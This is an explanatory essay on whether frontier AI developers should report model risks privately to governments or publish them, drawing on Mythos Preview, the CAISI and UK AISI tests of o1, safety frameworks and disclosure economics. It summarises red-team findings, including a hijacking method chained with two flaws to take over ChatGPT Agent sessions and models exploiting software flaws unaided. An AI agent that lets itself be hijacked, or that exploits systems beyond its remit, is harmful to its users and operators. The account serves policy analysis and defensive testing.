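# Confidential disclosure to governments versus public disclosure by AI developers

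## The two routes: reporting to governments and publishing

Companies that build frontier models, the most generally capable AI models of their time, are the first to learn facts about them, such as what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. In confidential disclosure, a company gives this information to a government body, an auditor or another named recipient who is not allowed to publish it. In public disclosure, the company publishes the information for anyone to read, check and use. Tiered disclosure combines the two, with one part for the public and a fuller account for named recipients. For most of the history of frontier AI, companies chose for themselves how to disclose. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now determine part of that choice, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a confidential pre-release review in the United States.

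### A model that finds software flaws

In early 2026 the American developer Anthropic had to choose between reporting to governments and publishing. On 24 February it gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in the model's system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards) that during testing the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and exploited them without human help. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Defenders can use such a model to repair software, but attackers can use it to break in.

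Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic announced on 7 April, different groups received different information and access. The maintainers of the affected software privately received the details of each flaw so that they could fix it. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access to the model itself, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The public received a system card and a technical account of some flaws that already had a fix. For many of the other flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the company releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April.

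Governments learned about the model through a separate channel. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) reported that, according to a company official, Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the US government, including staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company had also offered to help officials evaluate the model, though it was unclear whether they had accepted. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests and published the results. By then the model's existence was already public, because a draft blog post about it had leaked through a misconfigured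 publishing system two weeks before the announcement.

The public account of such a model lags behind what insiders know. Software companies conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they disclose it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows the same rule, and acknowledged that it could therefore give only illustrative examples of the more than 10,000 serious flaws its partners had found by then.

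### What there is to tell, and to whom

Besides capability results, such as scores from hacking tests, developers have other kinds of information they could disclose. They test their safeguards by trying to get forbidden answers past a model's training and filters, and a successful method is useful to anyone who wants to repeat it. They record incidents in which a model or its users caused harm or came close. They also know how they use unreleased models internally and how they guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Anthropic's staff, for example, worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

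The remaining kind of information is training details, some of which exist before the model does. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose ahead of a training run: the start and end dates, the computing power, the data, the expected capabilities, the location of the computers, the security measures and the teams that will test the result. Much of the value comes from combining these items, because researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. A government that knows the length of the run, the computing power and the size of the dataset can therefore estimate how capable the model should be, and it has grounds to question the company further if the company's own forecast differs.

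Recipients differ in what they can do with a disclosure. Safety institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI have technical staff who can test a model, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. A regulator can demand information and penalise a company that withholds it. Intelligence agencies have hacking expertise and interests of their own. A person familiar with several American agencies' thinking told Defense One that the agencies wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities, and the outlet noted that agencies stockpile hacking tools for later use. Telling the government about a model like Mythos Preview can therefore mean telling people who attack networks as well as people who defend them. Outside auditors are private bodies that examine a company and report to it, or to others under agreed terms.

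Developers also disclose information to each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information on weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority of a specific event. The Forum warned that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger reporting duties. This warning is plausible, though partly self-interested, because the Forum represents the companies that would have those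 duties.

Publication is irreversible and reaches all these recipients at once, as well as everyone else, including customers, journalists, competitors, attackers and researchers who might find an error.

### How a briefing or a test runs

In a briefing, a developer tells officials about a new capability or early results from its own tests, and the officials have to rely on the company's account. Pre-deployment access can let officials work with the model before release and gather their own evidence.

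Such a test starts with an agreement, which developers have signed voluntarily in the United States and Britain. The developer then provides access, often to things that no customer sees. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British testers received prototypes of the company's safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. They could also read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors users, and OpenAI switched off the mechanism that bans suspicious accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic gave government researchers comparable access in 2025, including to models at several stages of development. With this access, which a real attacker lacks, testers can find in weeks a weakness that an outsider might need much longer to find.

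The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 is the best documented example. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), using the names the two institutes had at the time, described the procedure:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for technical faults that might hide what the model could do.
2. They corrected the instructions and the test environments, and ran the full set.
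3. Some faults remained, so they made further corrections on the small set and ran everything again.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote a report.

The American team gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right answer or reached 100 messages. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

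The institutes acknowledged that their results had limits. They had the model for only a short time, it often mishandled its software tools, and users with months to experiment would probably get more out of it. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. The institutes warned readers not to conclude from the findings that the model was safe or fit for release. So when a company announces that a government tested its model, the public does not yet know what the officials concluded.

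The developer receives the findings first. The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial o1 results before the release, and in longer collaborations they share findings continuously. UK AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week from May to August 2025. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again. In July, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but by combining them with a method for hijacking the agent, the team could take over the user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described it publicly in September. This account comes from OpenAI, which wanted to promote the arrangement, but a fix within a day is strong evidence that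 the private channel can work for a flaw the developer is willing and able to repair.

The information then released to the public varies. The o1 report appeared thirteen days after the model did, but UK AISI did not publish its findings on biology, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.) On the British hacking tasks of "apprentice" difficulty, the web summary gives o1 a success rate of 36%, while the full report gives 46%. Readers can notice this discrepancy and ask about it only because both documents are public.

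UK AISI published detailed results for Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI added that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected one. Officials can evidently publish how dangerous a model is without giving instructions for carrying out the attack.

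### From voluntary promises to testing agreements

The first major set of commitments by AI companies included both routes. Seven leading companies made these voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. According to the White House, the companies agreed to share information on managing AI risks with governments, civil society, academics and one another, and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. The commitments did not specify which information should be reported to governments and which should be published.

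In October 2023 President Biden made part of the first promise mandatory with Executive Order 14110. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition in AGORA's archived copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), included models that automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, two and a half years before Mythos Preview. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but they did not have to publish any of it. In January 2024, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers would soon begin submitting this information. The requirement was based on that Act, a Cold War statute that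 gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Belfield quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that hostile actors might disable or manipulate such models, and that the government could not rely on a model without knowing how well its developer protected it.

The duty lasted little more than a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a rule for dividing information between the two routes. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Under the seventh paragraph, companies provide "public transparency" on how they assess and manage severe risks. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase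 risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share the more detailed information they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

The Seoul text thus makes publication the norm and requires a reason for any exception, but the company itself judges whether its reason is good enough. The commitments do not define "trusted actors" or provide a way to appeal. They do define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so signatories based in different countries would share their withheld details with different governments.

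Belfield tried to apply the rule to specific items and found it easiest for security. A company can state publicly that its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and confidentially give its government the details that would help a thief. The rule is harder to apply to training dates and computing power, because competitors could infer a product's release date or cost from them, but schools and employment services could use the advance warning to prepare. For most such items, Belfield concludes that companies must weigh the harms against the benefits, but leaves that difficult weighing to them.

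The testing agreements developed alongside these promises. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Within months, it and the British institute had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Because the agreements were voluntary, they survived the repeal of the executive order. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most accounts of its work use the earlier name.

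On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements with developers, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from across the government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI did not promise in the announcement to publish results. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports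 on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

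## The case for telling governments first and in private

Supporters of confidential disclosure can defend CAISI for no longer releasing some of its reports. They hold that a developer who discovers something dangerous about a model should tell the government before anyone else, and publish later or publish less. Some national security officials take this view, the Frontier Model Forum applies it to much of what companies know, and developers accept part of it in their own safety frameworks. People often conflate the four arguments for it, which justify different amounts of secrecy, with one justifying only a delay.

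### Findings that help attackers

A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is as useful to a criminal as it is to the company that has to repair them. The same is true of an unrepaired software flaw, or a test transcript in which a model correctly explains a step towards a biological weapon. If a developer publishes such a finding, attackers and defenders get it at the same time. Attackers can often use it sooner, because they need only one exposed target, while a repair has to reach every user. Telling only the government and the people who can fix the problem gives defenders a head start.

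Telling governments first and in private works only if the finding would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, and whether it would varies a good deal by field. Defenders must also be able to use the extra time, which is easier with a software flaw than with a general capability that no patch removes. Finally, the governments must keep the finding secret, even though a file of unrepaired weaknesses is itself worth stealing.

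Even where these arguments hold, they are a reason to withhold the method, not the existence of a test or its broad findings. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a single high-level goal. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It published the threshold, its preliminary judgement, the security measures it was taking and its plan to have government agencies test the model, but no flaws or attack techniques. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it added that it had paused one form of training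 for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

Even the bare news of such a capability makes the model's weights more attractive to thieves, which a defender of secrecy could cite as a reason not to disclose it. OpenAI tightened the protection of its weights at the same time. But the risk of theft is a stronger argument for better security, or for a short delay while the company puts it in place, than for lasting silence.

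Withholding also hurts defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate efforts by agencies and businesses to find their own weaknesses. Those limits apply to a tool rather than a document, but the trade-off is the same, since any defender not on the list of recipients has to work without what is withheld.

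### Candour, and what the Frontier Model Forum asks for

Developers may also say more in private. A rival can learn from a written account of a failure, a plaintiff's lawyer can quote it and a journalist can print it. A developer has less reason to soften the account, or to wait until the facts are certain, if the only reader is an official who is not allowed to pass it on.

The Frontier Model Forum calls voluntary information sharing "heavily trust-dependent". It warns that the value of sharing erodes quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that uncertainty about what the law allows companies to share worsens the problem. It therefore wants governments to keep voluntary sharing, including briefings to agencies, separate from formal incident reporting. A briefing does not require an incident, and the two sides agree on what is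 useful. A company must submit a formal report by a deadline after an event that meets set criteria.

The Forum would have companies report near misses, such as anomalies, false alarms and minor incidents, through the voluntary channel. It argues that a duty to report them all would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from raising early warnings.

The Forum is less exact about legal protection. It calls for "clearer frameworks and protections" but does not draft any. Its most specific request is that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report. The fears it lists imply that it also wants some shelter from penalties and lawsuits over what a company volunteers, and a guarantee that rivals will not benefit. For formal reporting, it wants narrow definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, written with input from the companies that must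 report. It also wants deadlines that a company can meet without having found the root cause.

The Forum's own list of fears includes regulatory penalties, which weaken the argument from candour. Confidentiality can keep a document from rivals, plaintiffs and the press, but the government that receives it also imposes the penalties. A company with something to hide from its regulator has the same reason to hide it in a private meeting. The argument is therefore stronger for disclosure to a testing body such as CAISI than to an authority that can impose fines. A legal shield could remove the reason to hide damaging facts, but if it covered the underlying conduct as well as the disclosure, a company could escape a penalty by volunteering them early. A narrower shield would stop officials from using the disclosure itself but let them act on evidence they obtained elsewhere.

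The Forum's division between incidents and near misses also lets the company decide which one a doubtful event was, and the government hears about near misses only if the company chooses to mention them. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year as evidence that sharing works, but it describes none of them in the brief, and they came from companies talking to each other. Companies' record on reporting incidents is a better test of whether they are equally frank with governments.

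The need for candour can justify keeping unfinished material private, such as preliminary results, doubts and near misses that a company would otherwise never write down. It gives little reason to keep completed test results private, and even less for facts the law requires the company to report, because the company must report those whether or not it trusts the government to keep them private.

### What officials know that outsiders do not

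Some results are hard to interpret without a security clearance. If a model answers questions about nuclear weapon design, an outside researcher cannot fully check the answers, because some of the knowledge needed is classified. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, which describes how it tests for severe risks, that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It planned to strengthen its safeguards in this area in consultation with the US government. Officials may also know which hostile groups are looking for help and what they still lack, and so may be able to judge whether a model provides it.

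In the nuclear case, the result must also stay secret, because an official who announced which of the model's answers were correct would be confirming classified facts.

The argument is weaker in other areas. Independent specialists can judge whether a software flaw is real, and much of what the public would like to know about a model, such as whether it deceives its users, requires no secret knowledge. Officials' better understanding of a result is a reason to give it to them, but not in itself a reason to keep it from everyone else. For example, government specialists read the transcripts of o1's hacking tests, and the two institutes still published a report.

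The argument also assumes that the result reaches the people with the relevant knowledge, and that they judge it on its merits. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, which helps the result reach those people. It is harder to be sure that they will judge it on its merits. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. This does not show that anyone changed a finding. But if officials keep their reasoning secret, outsiders can't look for signs of political pressure in it and have to rely on the officials' independence.

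American officials have kept more secret than this argument can easily justify. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, which may be defensible, since publishing a precise threshold could reveal what the government fears most. But CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had also not published the voluntary framework for testing models that it finalised in August. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the measures under discussion that month as secret and reported lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. Rules about who tests a model and when need not contain intelligence about threats, and where they do, officials can remove those passages and publish the rest.

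### Time to act before release

A government that hears about a dangerous model a month before its release can repair its own systems, warn hospitals and power companies, and ask the developer to wait. This is the argument closest to what American officials have asked for. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, which implies that even friendly governments should wait.

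Telling officials before a model's release may not be early enough. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A company that briefs officials shortly before a launch has therefore already taken some of the risk. Officials also need to be able to act on the warning, and the Frontier Model Forum itself cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. Private companies run much of the software at risk, so officials have to pass the warning on, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Telling governments first helps even less if another developer is about to release an equally capable model.

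This argument supports telling the government first, but not telling only the government. It is much weaker once the model is on general sale and defenders have had time to prepare. Advance warning can also sometimes be public. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after telling the public about the model's possible capabilities. That gave every defender time to prepare, including those no government would have thought to contact. Attackers heard the same warning but could make only limited use of it without the model.

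### What Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will detect and handle severe risks, contain wording much weaker than a firm commitment to notify governments. One might expect a firm commitment from developers who found these arguments convincing.

Google comes closest to a general promise to inform governments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, applies to Google DeepMind's models and defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If Google judges that a model has reached such a level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this helps to make frontier AI safer. The information "may include" facts about the model,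 test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and proprietary concerns.

The word "unmitigated" matters most here, because it means a model could pass the threshold for cyberattacks without triggering any notice if Google considered its own safeguards sufficient. An outside official would want to check that judgement above all. At earlier stages, Google says only that it "may engage" governments where appropriate. The promise has hardly changed since February 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) set the same condition and also used the words "aim to share".

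Anthropic writes "will" more often, but mostly about publication. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists eight governance measures, none of which is notifying a government. Anthropic does make one promise to officials in the policy. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend measures for early detection and response, and share both with "policymakers". The promise has no deadline, does not specify which policymakers, and covers threats in general rather than a particular model's test results. By contrast, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed.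 Under that rule, a government could learn of such a model at the same time as everyone else.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, commits the company only to reporting legally reportable incidents to the authorities within the required deadlines. In other cases, OpenAI will consider whether outreach is "advisable". In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will publish test results and its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. In August 2026, the company said it would revise this framework.

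*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across the industry. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. The paper concluded that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" limit what regulators can verify. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date, but the criticism of the wording still applies to the passages on governments.

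All three developers have gone further than these texts require, through their testing agreements with CAISI and, in Anthropic's case, the briefings on Mythos Preview. But the agreements are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine versions since September 2023.

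## The case for publishing by default

Companies' promises to inform governments are weak and easy to withdraw. Some people instead want developers to publish their safety plans and test results by default, and to justify whatever they leave out. Most of them accept that an attack method or an unfixed flaw should stay secret for a time, but they don't accept telling officials about everything else as a substitute for telling the public.

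Publishing by default has supporters who agree on little else, including a libertarian think tank, non-profit researchers who want to extend securities law to AI, and Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A month after the veto, they jointly proposed more transparency.

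### Checking claims and holding companies to promises

Developers design many of their own safety tests and judge the results themselves. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complains that companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Publishing the tests as well as the conclusions lets other people check those judgments. OpenAI, for instance, published the multiple-choice tests it had used to judge whether its o1-preview model could help someone make a biological weapon. An independent analyst concluded that the tests could not settle whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

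Readers of a report can spot a bad inference or a missing test, but they usually can't repeat the experiment, because they have neither the unreleased model nor a version without its guardrails. Government testers may have both. Publication is therefore a better check on a company's reasoning than on its raw results.

Publishing by default also shifts the burden of justification. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, works with developers and sees material the public does not. According to the essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators like METR have to justify in advance why each item they want to share bears on the risk they are studying. If publication were the default, the company would have to justify withholding the item instead. The essay goes further than most supporters of publication do, since it considers opening up companies' research as a whole.

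Promises to publish are also easier to enforce than promises to brief officials. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new public models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Outsiders noticed both omissions because the documents should have been public. If the companies had promised only to brief officials, outsiders would not have known if a briefing was late. The risk to a company's reputation is a weak sanction, though, when the promise is vague. Transformer acknowledged that some people argued Google had kept its word, because the commitment did not require the report to appear with the model.

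Courts need firmer disclosure rules to enforce, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed putting them in law. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card when they released a model, though they could redact sensitive passages. Anthropic mentioned possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. Anthropic also wanted to prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures later, as their models became more powerful.

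The proposal suited Anthropic, which already published both kinds of document and whose rivals would have had to do the same. It would also have left each company to write its own framework, so a company could have made commitments that are hard to break, such as promising only to "consider" something. The system card would have been due only at release, so the law would not have required Anthropic to tell the public anything about a model like Mythos Preview during the weeks when only its staff were using it.

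Securities law offers a different way to make companies publish. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about anything "material", meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to invest. They file an annual report, Form 10-K, and announce major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K and a standing section on AI risks to Form 10-K. Its model is a 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, which it credits with making reports faster and more comparable. It also proposes reversing a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private, because otherwise the new duties would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, both private when the paper appeared.

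The paper examined more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. This is only suggestive, because the figure doesn't measure how much bad news the companies had to report. Lawsuits are another sign that investors feel misled. The paper counts 7 securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025.

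The public might want to know more than what matters to investors. Strauss and colleagues deliberately base their scheme on effects on a company's operations, customers and finances, and leave out abstract capabilities. A model that could help someone make a weapon, but has not yet affected its developer's business, might not count as material until after it has caused harm.

### What legislators can see, and what officials can hide

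Ball and Kokotajlo argue for transparency on democratic grounds in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They note that every leading developer says it wants democratic deliberation about AI policy, and argue that this is impossible if the public and even many specialists do not know what the companies are building. An uninformed legislature could pass a harmful law or fail to pass a necessary one. They also consider a future in which only the developers and a few senior American officials know about systems of world-changing power, which they regard as a concentration of power incompatible with republican government.

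Confidential disclosure would not prevent that outcome, since the senior officials in the example are the ones who would receive the reports.

They propose four remedies. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan, but not how it achieved it. The government's AI safety institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases, the arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary and without having to wait for official approval. Finally, the law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

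The duty to announce a capability when the company first observes it is the most demanding of the four, and it would have covered Mythos Preview before its release. An anonymous notice would protect the company from some competitive harm, but nobody could hold an unnamed company to its promises. There are also so few frontier developers that the company might be identified anyway. The later *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from Kokotajlo's group, breaks the question into smaller parts: who should see algorithmic secrets, who should have real-time access to data centres, who should know about experiments in progress, and after what delay.

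Officials can bury a finding just as companies can. Londoño (2026) makes this argument in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation. He was responding to the White House's decision not to publish its testing framework. In his view, official tests exist to give the public a second opinion on developers' claims. If the criteria or evaluators are secret, the public cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits, through political favour, or because someone overlooked a serious flaw. Nor can the public tell whether a model failed because the government was punishing a company it dislikes.

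Londoño also notes that if a developer makes a false safety claim and the government approves the model anyway, it is unclear whether courts can still hold the developer liable for the damage. He accepts secrecy for details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. His conclusion that a framework like this is worse than none goes further than his argument supports, because a secret test can still find a flaw that the developer then fixes, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent did.

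### Why companies with poor results stay silent

If customers value safety, companies might publish without any law requiring it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why this could happen. Buyers will assume that any product information a seller withholds is unfavourable, according to his analysis, and Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose that the safety of companies' models ranges evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and that customers pay according to the safety they expect. If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the remaining silent ones average 0.25, and every company between 0.25 and 0.5 now gains by publishing. The average of the silent companies keeps falling, in a process economists call unravelling, until only the very worst has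 nothing to gain.

Unravelling depends on publication costing nothing. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of lecture notes from Stanford, explains what changes when it has a fixed cost, as in a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. Call the cost c, and let T be the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. By publishing, that company receives T − c. By staying silent, it receives the average quality of all the silent companies, which lies halfway between 0 and T. The two must be equal:

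T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

At a cost of 0.1, companies below 0.2 say nothing. A company at 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying to publish, but customers treat it as a 0.1 if it stays silent among the others. A higher cost silences more companies:

| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Quality that customers assume of a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, except the very worst | 0 |
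| 0.1 | those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | those below 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | all | 0.5 |

For an AI developer, the cost of publishing includes writing the report, the lawsuits it might prompt, and whatever rivals learn from it. The companies with the worst results stay silent, and those are the results the public has most reason to want to know. If companies stay silent when their results are below 0.2, customers can tell that a silent company is below that level, but not whether it is at 0.19 or 0.01.

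A second obstacle is that outsiders often do not know whether a company has any results to publish, so a company with bad results can hide among companies that never ran the test. In the weeks before Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the system at all. Ronald Dye modelled this situation in 1985. In the version of his model in Smith's notes, applied to the same scale of 0 to 1 with no cost of publishing, companies with results below about 0.24 stay silent if outsiders see a one-in-ten chance that a company has no results. If the chance is one in two, the threshold rises to about 0.41.

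If companies had to list the tests they have run, they could no longer hide that a test took place, even if the results stayed confidential. But a company could still avoid bad results by not testing, so a duty to publish results works best alongside a duty to test.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later finding by Verrecchia that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because silence then hurts them more. Developers can more easily withhold safety test results when specialists still dispute what the tests mean.

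The model also explains why a company might welcome a general custom of secrecy. With a publication cost of 0.1, a company that does not yet know its own quality can expect 0.42 after subtracting the cost of any publication. It could expect 0.5 if it could commit in advance never to publish, and 0.40 if a law made everyone publish. In this example, compulsory publication lowers the average by only 0.02 compared with voluntary publication, and it reveals the quality of every company in the bottom fifth.

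Smith notes that, in practice, managers disclose bad news more often than the models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for frankness. The models also assume that disclosures are truthful, which requires an auditor or a credible threat of legal action. In AI, it is also not always obvious which results are bad news. A company that announces that its system has dangerous hacking abilities is also advertising a capable product, so it may be more willing to publish that result than evidence that the system deceives users.

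### What a private channel does to silence

Supporters of confidential disclosure can use the same model. A confidential report costs a company less than a public one because rivals and plaintiffs do not see it. If that cost is only 0.02, and the company cares about an official's opinion as much as a customer's, every company at or above 0.04 will report. The government then hears from most of the companies that would have told the public nothing. This is a large gain for an official who worries mainly about the worst AI models.

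However, the public can no longer draw conclusions from a company's silence. When good companies normally publish, a missing report is a warning sign. Once a company can respectably say that it has told the government instead, its silence is as consistent with a quality of 0.9 as with 0.1. If all companies disclose privately instead of publishing, customers have to go back to assuming a quality of 0.5 for each one.

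Officials could restore some of this information by acting on what they learn. Suppose the public knows that the government blocks every model with a quality below 0.2. Any released model is then at least that good, and the average released model has a quality of 0.6. Customers can rely on this only if they know the threshold and trust officials to apply it to every company alike. Secret criteria, of the kind Londoño criticises, hide the threshold and make it harder to trust that officials apply it evenly.

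### Whether the public trusts companies and officials

Recent polls suggest that few Americans would take either group at its word. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

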